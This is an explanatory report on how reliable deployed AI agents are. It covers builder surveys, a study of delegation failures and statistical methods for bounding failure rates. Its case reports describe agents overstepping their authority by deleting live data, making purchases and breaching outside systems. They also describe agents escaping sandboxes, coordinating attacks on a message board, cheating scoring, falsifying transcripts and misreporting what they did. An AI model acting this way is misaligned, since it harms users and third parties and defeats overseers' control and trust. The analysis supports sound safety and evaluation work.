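Builders give up capability in other ways too. Many prescribe the order of the steps and leave the model to handle each one. About 70% use a model without training it further, although reinforcement learning has produced large gains on benchmarks. Builders told the researchers that written instructions need fewer examples than further training does and carry over better to a new model. Even so, a newer model can break a working agent, because the instructions, tests and harness were fitted to the old model's behaviour. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside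 its replacement.

Teams also choose users and tasks for which mistakes do less harm. Just over half of the agents serve the company's own employees, and several teams said they started there because errors matter less and supervision is easier. Agents that serve outsiders usually assist an expert, who makes the final check. One agent, for example, prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval. Speed is rarely a priority. 66% of the systems are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and some teams process requests overnight. An agent that is slow by software standards can still be ten times as fast as a person, which leaves time for somebody to review its work.

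Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that agents are more consistent on narrow tasks with few tools, and this practice supports that. It also means that an agent's success in production is weak evidence of how the underlying model would behave with more freedom. A service may be reliable mostly because of the step limit and the person at the end.

For 74% of the systems, builders also rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work, and three quarters of the teams use no formal benchmark. Many of those teams rely on expert feedback or A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. An A/B test can show that the new version is better than the old one, but the team won't know how often either version fails unless someone checks each result for errors.

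Builders named reliability as their top development challenge. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues define reliability as consistent correct behaviour over time. Their answer is good evidence of where builders spend their effort, but it doesn't measure how unreliable their agents are. A bank whose agent makes one error in 10,000 transfers might name reliability as its main difficulty, while a marketing company whose agent fails every tenth time might not.

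The study also provides little evidence about failed projects. The researchers recruited survey respondents through an agent conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, and found their first interviewees through personal contacts. They set out to study successful deployments, so companies that had tried an agent and given up would rarely appear. Only 86 of the 306 responses concerned deployed systems, but many of the other projects were probably still in development. The sample is also small. Even if all 86 respondents answered the question about steps, the 68% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way from random variation alone.

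The data end in November 2025, which is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what companies do now. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and o3's 50% horizon was about two hours. Many builders have presumably raised their step limits since. Their reasons for caution are probably less out of date than the percentages, because replacing a model with a more capable one can still break a working agent, and somebody still has to notice the errors. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues also present their results as evidence of how builders think and advise against treating the percentages as fixed.

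### Finished tasks and broken expectations

An agent can complete a task in a way the user would never have agreed to. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call this a delegation failure in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They exclude simple inability, such as failing to fix a bug, and look only at how the agent behaved while it worked.

To find examples, they collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They drew up a list of failure types from a sample of posts and then had a language model, GPT-5.1, search the whole collection. It found 6,623 instances of delegation failure across 4,367 posts. These instances fall into seven groups.

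| Group | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Runs on long after it has stopped making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | Says it updated every file when it missed one |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Makes a consequential change without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds more certain than it should |
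| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals other customers' names and bookings |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Skips the failing tests it was asked to fix |

A record such as OpenAI's would miss many of these failures. If an agent repairs the right program but also rewrites three files it was told to leave alone, a classifier that looks only at the outcome would count a success, though the user may well disagree. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues in which people often regretted delegating to an agent that had overstepped its authority, even when they rated the final result as successful. The standard of reliability used here counts unacceptable side effects as failures, so the 46% is probably too high.

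The Reddit figures can't be turned into a failure rate. About 2.7% of the posts describe a delegation failure, but nobody knows how many tasks the writers had delegated, and people are more likely to post about an agent that wrecked their project than about one that worked. More than a quarter of the posts come from one community devoted to Claude, and most of the larger communities are about coding.

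The count of instances is probably too low as well. When the researchers compared GPT-5.1's labels with their own on 95 posts, 95% of the model's labels were right, but it had missed about a third of the failures. The true share missed may be higher, because the model had already flagged 70 of those posts as containing a failure. The other 25 were a random sample, and at the rate the model found, a sample of that size would contain fewer than one failure report on average. The test therefore provides very little evidence about failures in posts the model had not flagged.

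Complaints have changed over time. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of instances to 21%, while the share of problems with stopping and resources increased. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions, so users gave them larger jobs, which give an agent more opportunity to waste time and money. That is plausible, but part of the increase may be due to the shares adding up to 100%, since a fall in one group raises the combined share of the others.

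To learn how common each failure is, the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. They first asked each person to recall a time when an agent had failed to meet expectations. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types in the seven groups. The researchers then showed each person short scenarios of five types and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. With this prompting, every type was reported by at least one person.

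The three ways of counting gave very different rankings. The types that people recalled unprompted were no more likely than others to be recognised in the scenarios, and the types that were common on Reddit were no more likely than others to be common among the respondents. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had recalled it unprompted, and it made up only 1.3% of the Reddit instances. A company that relies on complaints to learn what its agents do wrong could therefore be badly misled.

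Prompting helps people remember failures, but it doesn't make the sample larger or more representative. The respondents were volunteers who used agents almost constantly, 45% of them worked in software engineering, and only 14 to 17 people judged each type of failure. Five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, which is consistent with a true share of about 13% to 53% among such users. Respondents also reported only whether a failure had ever happened to them, so someone who had seen it once in a thousand tasks gave the same answer as someone who saw it daily.

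Research effort doesn't follow users' experience either. Agents that keep running without making progress are among the failures users experience most, yet Mittal and colleagues found less research on this problem than on any other. Only one of 14 people had seen an agent expose information, but that is one of three types of failure with an established research community. Security researchers have good reason to study rare failures that can be catastrophic, but a company whose agents get stuck would find little published work to help it.

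No survey can count failures that users never noticed. Respondents rated the most severe types of failure as the hardest to notice, and reported more experience of the types that are easy to notice. Users can see flattery in an agent's reply, but an agent that bypasses a security control to finish a task may leave no sign of it there. Five people in 17 had seen this happen, and others may have had it happen without noticing.

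## Case reports of agents that went wrong

A case report covers a single failure in far more detail than a survey can, sometimes with a full record of what the agent did. It proves that the failure is possible and may establish the cause. But a company can't use it to estimate how often to expect the same failure, because nobody publishes how many similar tasks went well.

The five cases below range from an unwanted purchase of eggs to a break-in at another company. Tighter permissions would have prevented the simpler cases, whatever the model did. The break-in is harder to deal with because the agents got past restrictions that their developer had tested.

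### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures by where they arise. The booking agent can illustrate each level.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | One part, such as the model, the data or a tool, gives a wrong result | The model misreads the booking date |
| Operating loop | The agent skips a check, retries without limit or asks for help too late | It cancels a ticket before the customer says yes |
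| Conduct | The agent exceeds its authority or breaks rules on honesty, privacy or safety | It issues a certificate that the policy forbids |
| Network and governance | Agents mislead each other, or people supervise them badly | Two agents each rely on the other to check a refund |

The levels overlap, and a severe incident can involve all four. A Deloitte Australia report for the government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, which Pan and colleagues treat as mainly a component failure. None of the five cases here is a component failure alone. A model's mistake usually becomes an incident only when the agent acts on it and nothing stops the action.

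### Two agents with more access than they needed

In February 2025 Fowler, a journalist at The Washington Post, asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. To search, Operator needed Fowler's logins for grocery delivery services, and those accounts held saved credit cards. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, Operator placed a $31.43 order on Instacart, although OpenAI had said the agent would ask for confirmation before any purchase.

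The agent skipped a required check, a failure of the operating loop, and spent money when Fowler had asked only for a price, a failure of conduct. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, and promised stricter confirmation. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". That suggests the company knew of other cases, but it doesn't show how common they were.

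The second case could have been much more expensive. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. In response, Replit automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

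The deletion was a failure of conduct, but Replit's main repair addressed governance. The agent could change live data while building and testing software, and the freeze evidently did not remove that ability. The false statement about the rollback was a component failure that could have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on recovering the data.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain its behaviour produces a plausible account whether or not it is true. This agent was also wrong about the rollback.

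Published summaries can be wrong too. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, wrongly describes the data loss as permanent. Anyone who used such entries to estimate how much harm agents do would greatly overestimate the harm in this case.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, to help it decide which safeguards they needed. Each agent had to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without internet access. They could install software from an internal service but did not have permission to contact each other. OpenAI had left out many of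 the safeguards in its public products, and its monitors of models' written reasoning did not cover these tests.

The agents found flaws in the shared internal software, set up a message board there and reached the internet. An inquiry by METR and the research group Redwood Research estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used stolen credentials, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

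KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI then quarantined the main model, delayed large training runs and began requiring monitors whenever models at least as capable as that one use tools in training or evaluation.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Most had already got their flags by cheating, and they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

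Pan and colleagues find all four levels in incidents like this. An agent discovers a way out of the test environment (component), continues past the intended boundary (operating loop), affects real systems without authority (conduct) and reveals weak oversight of the test (governance). The agents' influence on each other made the conduct worse. One paused because its instructions didn't cover an attack on an outside company, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Others read the same board and refused to take part.

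### A government portal and a real software project

An OpenAI agent also got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June 2026. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". But three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

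The improper access was followed by a failure of governance. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, a delay Albanese called "way too long". The government may have contributed to the delay, since *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

The remaining case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was running a cybersecurity test with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

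The institute then repeated the scenario under changed conditions, which most case reports do not do. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This counts against the explanation that the model had mistaken a real project for part of the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when nothing suggests a test.

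### Which guarantees would have prevented them

| Case | Main levels | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's purchase | Operating loop, conduct | A proof that no payment goes through without the user's confirmation |
| Replit's deletion | Conduct, governance | A proof that the agent cannot change live data |
| Hugging Face | All four | A proof covering the shared software as well as the sandbox, or an earlier decision to stop |
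| Medicare portal | Conduct, governance | A proof that the agent can contact only approved systems |
| UK institute's test | Conduct, governance | A proof that the agent can act only on approved targets |

Most of these proofs would be about ordinary software outside the model, such as a reference monitor that refuses any payment without recorded approval. Even without a proof, the same restrictions, if they had worked as intended, would have stopped the Operator and Replit agents. Replit's agent could not have deleted live data if its credentials had only given it access to a test copy, however it interpreted the empty query results.

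A proof that OpenAI's sandbox was secure would not necessarily have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but its isolation depended on the shared software having no flaws that an agent could exploit. A proof that assumed there were no such flaws would have been logically valid, but the agents would still have escaped because the assumption was false.

Probability bounds and measured failure frequencies don't block any action. Someone could have used them to decide against running an agent, but only if the earlier tests resembled the conditions in which it failed. Tests on solvable tasks, for instance, would have given little warning of what OpenAI's agents did with tasks they could not solve.

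Accountability would have helped most at OpenAI. A team there noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue. If one person had been responsible for stopping the tests and had seen both warnings, the attack might never have started. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

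Accountability also depends on records that the agent cannot alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small, easily spotted tests, but an investigator could not always count on that.

### Persistence, aims or permissions

These incidents have competing explanations, and they suggest different remedies. One is that the agents were too persistent. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's description of the main model in the break-in as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and some of these were impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore

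$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. This is strong evidence that failure at the assigned task set off most of the misconduct. If so, rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible, as OpenAI now plans to do, should prevent much of it.

Another explanation is that the models had acquired bad aims in training. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own test environment, and that this became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model. Some agents stopped working on their tasks and instead collected credentials and access for the group. Many wrote that the attack was out of scope but joined it anyway. However, Greenblatt (2026), summarising the joint inquiry, reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their attempts to falsify transcripts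 were mostly aimed at the scoring program.

Persistence is hard to separate from bad aims, because an agent that will break any limit to finish its task in practice has a bad aim. OpenAI lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as a form of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended.

The third explanation, careless permissions, explains the purchase and the deletion well and also matters in the break-in. When OpenAI later tested models with the harness and instructions from its public product, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers. OpenAI had also never given the agents internet access, so they ended up with broader permissions than it intended.

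Some agents joined the attack while others with the same access refused, so permissions can't explain the difference. Most likely, weak restrictions made the harm possible, while training and impossible tasks made agents attempt it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports a similar view among researchers, who expect that better security alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

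OpenAI is more optimistic about monitoring. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the system would detect a new kind of incident, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this one.

### The missing denominator

Suppose that agents attempt $n$ tasks, a share $p$ of them end in a serious failure, people notice a share $d$ of those failures, and companies publish a share $r$ of the ones noticed. The expected number of published cases is

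$$N = n \times p \times d \times r.$$

The public sees only $N$ and cannot work out $p$ from it. If companies ran twice as many tasks and published 40% of noticed failures instead of 10%, the number of published cases would rise eightfold even if agents were just as reliable as before. The breach in Australia took place in June but became public only in September, so the incident count for a given month can change long afterwards.

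Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives only to classify causes. To estimate a rate, as they did for self-driving cars, they would need a record of exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often don't even agree on how to measure the failure rate of single agents.

The Hugging Face case is unusual because we know roughly how many agents were run. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands in these experiments. If there were at least 20,000, at most about 6% used the message board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. These percentages would be badly misleading as a general failure rate, because the tests combined reduced safeguards, impossible tasks and an unusually persistent model. The 700 attackers also recruited and encouraged each other, so they don't count as 700 independent failures. Without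 the message board, there might have been almost no attackers.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. That would show much more about what causes the incidents, but researchers could calculate failure rates only if companies also logged the tasks that went well.

### California's suit against OpenAI

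On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in and other incidents. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. It argues that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also accuses the company of deceiving the public about safety and calls its practices a public nuisance.

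*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. Without those details and the number of tests, the figure doesn't show how likely any one test was to go wrong. But even without a precise rate, dozens of earlier losses of control would be enough to make another foreseeable to a developer, provided they came before July.

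OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it published and to its stronger safeguards. Pan and colleagues lend the first point some support, since they also cite incident reports from Anthropic and Meta about their models' cybersecurity tests. But that point could weaken a defence on foreseeability, because if every major laboratory already knew of the problem before July, OpenAI could hardly have been surprised by it.

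The warnings in May and June are better evidence for the state, because they show that OpenAI had reason to expect its agents to escape their sandboxes again. It is less clear that anyone should have predicted an attack on another company, and OpenAI says the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about. But the tests were meant to see whether models could exploit software flaws, so it was plausible that they would find new ones in the software around them. OpenAI's wording varies on whether it should have acted sooner. The Next Web quotes the technical report as saying that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the company's summary says they "should have".

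Some of the state's other evidence dates from after July, so it can't show what OpenAI knew then. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the suit mentions OpenAI's October disclosure that internal agents could disable monitoring, and research the company published a month later on capable models becoming harder to supervise. This evidence may still support the state's request for a court order to change OpenAI's practices.

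That order could matter more than the fines. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. At that rate, a defendant would owe only $200,000 for 80 violations, though a court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue.

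## What statistics can certify from a finite number of trials

In a controlled test, unlike a collection of case reports, the tester knows how many tasks the agent attempted, so the results can support a numerical limit on how often it fails. A few thousand trials without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, but ruling out a rate of one in a billion would take more trials than anyone could practically run. These limits also hold only if failures are independent and future requests resemble the tested ones, conditions that agents often don't meet.

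### How errors build up over a long task

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, that the steps are independent and that any error ruins the task. The agent then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

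An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of hundred-step tasks. To finish 99% of them, it needs a per-step success rate of $0.99^{1/100} \approx 0.9999$, or about one error in 10,000 steps.

The second result requires fewer assumptions than the first. The chance of at least one error in $n$ steps cannot exceed $n$ times the chance of an error at each step, however the errors are related, so an error rate of one in 10,000 steps is always low enough to complete 99% of 100-step tasks. But the 37% is correct only if errors at different steps are independent. If a booking agent misunderstands one customer in a hundred, gets every step wrong for that customer, and makes no other errors, it is right 99% of the time at each step and completes 99% of tasks.

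The formula also assumes that a step is equally hard in a short task and in a long one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* tested this with chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Qwen3-8B, an open model, worked through 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

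Squaring the short-task success rate of 87% predicts that 76% of the long runs would be right to the end, but the paper's figures imply that at most 22% were. Most of the extra difficulty on the early steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). For a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps fell even more, by about 32 percentage points, when the task had 96 steps. These results show that multiplying success rates from short tests can greatly overestimate success on long tasks, though tests of two small models on arithmetic can't show how large the effect is for a booking agent.

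### Checking and recovery

An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better than $p^n$. Let each step go wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and let a check catch a share $d$ of the errors before they have any effect. If the agent repeats a step until the check passes, and the check never rejects correct work, an error gets through with probability

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon(1-d)}{1-\varepsilon d}.$$

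If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and a check catches 90% of those errors, the remaining error rate $\varepsilon'$ is about 0.1% per step. The agent then finishes 90% of hundred-step tasks, compared with 37% without the check. A check that catches 99% of errors raises the completion rate to 99%. For long tasks, improving the check can therefore be as valuable as improving the model.

Frequent checks also save work. If a perfect check comes only at the end, the agent needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 270 steps. With a check after every ten steps, it repeats only the ten-step stretches that fail and needs about 111 steps.

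The arithmetic experiments support this. When the model started the second half of a chain from the correct intermediate value, its failure rate per six-step block was only 1.4% to 4.6%, about the same as in a short task. The correct value is easy to supply in arithmetic, and a booking agent can similarly read the reservation back from the database, but half of a research report is much harder to verify.

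Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much more often than an older one, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. But retries help only if they don't share the original error. An agent that has misread the cancellation policy will probably misread it again, and may apply the same wrong reading when it checks its own work. Recovery also comes too late if the agent has already released the customer's seat.

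### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of accumulating errors to METR's time horizons. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon. As with a radioactive atom, $h$ is a half-life, and doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

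The model fixes every other horizon. For 80%,

$$\frac{t_{0.8}}{h} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own, which has one more parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Across models, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which gives ratios between 0.17 and 0.25. The ratios estimated from the larger test suite of January 2026 are mostly lower still.

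| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.26 |

These models fail more often on short tasks than their half-lives predict. Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

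$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $k$ determines how the risk of failure changes during the task. Setting $k = 1$ gives the half-life model, and a lower $k$ means the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $k$ at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With $k = 0.6$, the predicted ratio is $0.32^{1/0.6} \approx 0.15$, the same as GPT-5's.

But a low ratio can't show that the risk falls during a task, because differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can also produce one. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its risk of failure stays constant during each task, yet its overall 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is 44 minutes, which again gives a ratio of 0.15. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can produce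 METR's curve exactly whenever the ratio is 0.25 or less.

Repeated runs favour the explanation based on difficulty, because METR's runs of the same task agree much more often than they would by chance. The paper also re-analysed METR's data using the chance that two runs both succeed, and found no evidence of falling risk. In its main analysis, the risk seemed to rise for nine of the ten leading models, but it did so for none of them when the paper used only tasks that METR had timed people on. Both results assume that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the whole of a short one, and this assumption was false in the arithmetic experiments.

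Some of the mismatch may also arise because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon falls between two and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks in that range are barely harder for AI, so a small difference in difficulty corresponds to a large difference in human time.

At higher success rates, the estimated horizon depends heavily on which curve is used. The half-life model gives Opus 4.6 a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while METR's formula gives about 19 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's type of curve predicts, although the two fit the data almost equally well. A company that needs 99% reliability therefore has to test for it directly.

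### Clean trials and the rule of three

Suppose that the booking agent handles $n$ independent test requests without a forbidden cancellation. If its true failure rate is $q$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. A bound of one in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and two failures raise it to about $6.3/n$.

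For software, 300,000 trials can be feasible. An airline can run thousands of simulated customers at once, and at a dollar a conversation the test would cost $300,000. With live requests, an agent that handles 40,000 cancellation requests a month would need seven and a half months without a failure, and a new model or policy during that time would restart the count.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task are not. In Rabanser and colleagues' airline tests, each model had 78 runs covering only 26 tasks. If a model had no violations, counting every run as a separate trial would give an upper bound of 3.8% on its violation rate. But if it did the same thing every time it saw a task, there would be only 26 independent trials, and the bound would be 11%.

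A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. If an airline reaches 300,000 trials by running 1,000 tasks 300 times each, and the correlation is 0.5, it has about as much information as 2,000 independent trials would provide. Its bound is then about one in 670 instead of one in 100,000. More tasks are worth much more than more repetitions.

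The test must also detect failures. If the checker finds only a share $s$ of them, a record with no detected failures supports a bound of $3/(ns)$, so a checker that misses half of the failures doubles the bound. Choosing the best of several versions can also make the result unreliable. Suppose a company tests 20 versions whose true failure rates all equal the bound. Each has a 5% chance of a clean record, but there is a 64% chance that at least one will have one. If the company releases a version with a clean record and reports only that version's test, the stated confidence is too high. The company would have to test the chosen version again on new requests.

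### Failures too rare to test for

Two papers from 1993 made the classic case that testing cannot establish extreme reliability. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours, a level familiar from civil aviation. By the rule of three, showing this by testing takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running in parallel, it would still take 340 years.

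Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. Reliability-growth models, which predict future failures from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults, still need too much testing to predict such low failure rates. Calculating the reliability of several versions of a program used together depends on the versions failing independently, which tests can't confirm at such low rates either.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose that an observer initially considers every failure rate equally plausible and then sees a system run for a time $t$ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time $u$ without failing is

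$$\int_0^\infty t e^{-qt} \cdot e^{-qu}\,dq = \frac{t}{t+u}.$$

When $u = t$, this is one half. After 300,000 clean cancellations, an airline with no other evidence should give even odds that the next 300,000 will also be clean. To be 99% confident of a clean month, it would need 99 clean months. An observer with good reasons to expect a very low failure rate can be more confident, but mostly because of those reasons, since feasible testing adds little.

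Most agents don't need to meet aviation's standard. For an error such as issuing an unearned $50 certificate, one failure in 1,000 requests may be tolerable, and testing can establish a rate that low. The argument applies to agents' worst actions, such as wiping a company's records or attacking an outside system. If an agent made a million tool calls a day, a rate of one such action per ten million calls would still produce one about every ten days. Certifying that rate would take 30 million trials under realistic conditions without a failure.

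Engineers can look for rare failures by making tests harsher than normal use. Pan and colleagues call this accelerated testing, and for AI it includes heavier use, deliberately injected errors and hostile inputs. Engineers find dangerous failures much faster this way, but they can't work out how often those failures will happen in service unless they also know how often the harsh conditions occur there. If an agent fails in 1% of simulated server outages, and outages affect one request in 1,000, failures during outages will average one per 100,000 requests. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a determined attacker will appear.

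### Conformal prediction

A bound on failures tells the airline whether to use the agent at all. Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, helps it decide which requests to send to a person. For the booking agent, it could work like this:

1. The airline collects 999 past requests for which its staff have established the right action.
2. It gives each request a score, which is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right action. A high score means the model was far from choosing it.
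3. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest as a threshold.
4. For a new request, the agent lists every action whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the list has exactly one action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

The list contains the right action with a probability of at least 95%. The proof assumes only that the 999 old requests and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new request's score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it falls within the lowest 950 at least 95% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces long lists and therefore constant requests for help.

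In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues used this method for robots that take their plans from a language model. To cover tasks with several steps, they scored each whole sequence by its least confident step. This avoids multiplying together separate guarantees for each step, but the overall guarantee still assumes that the person helping the robot answers its questions correctly.

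The 95% is an average over all requests, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of request. If 90% of requests are simple and 10% are complicated, coverage could be 98.9% for the simple ones and only 60% for the rest. The average also includes requests that go to a person. If the agent acts alone on half of all requests, every error could fall in that half, and its error rate there could be 10%. The airline would have to measure that rate separately.

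The method also needs a lot of data. To guarantee an error rate of one in 100,000, it needs at least 99,999 past requests, because with fewer the threshold has to admit every possible action. A related method, conformal risk control, limits an expected loss, such as the average amount of wrongly paid refunds. It needs similar amounts of data, because its calculation allows for the largest possible loss on the next request.

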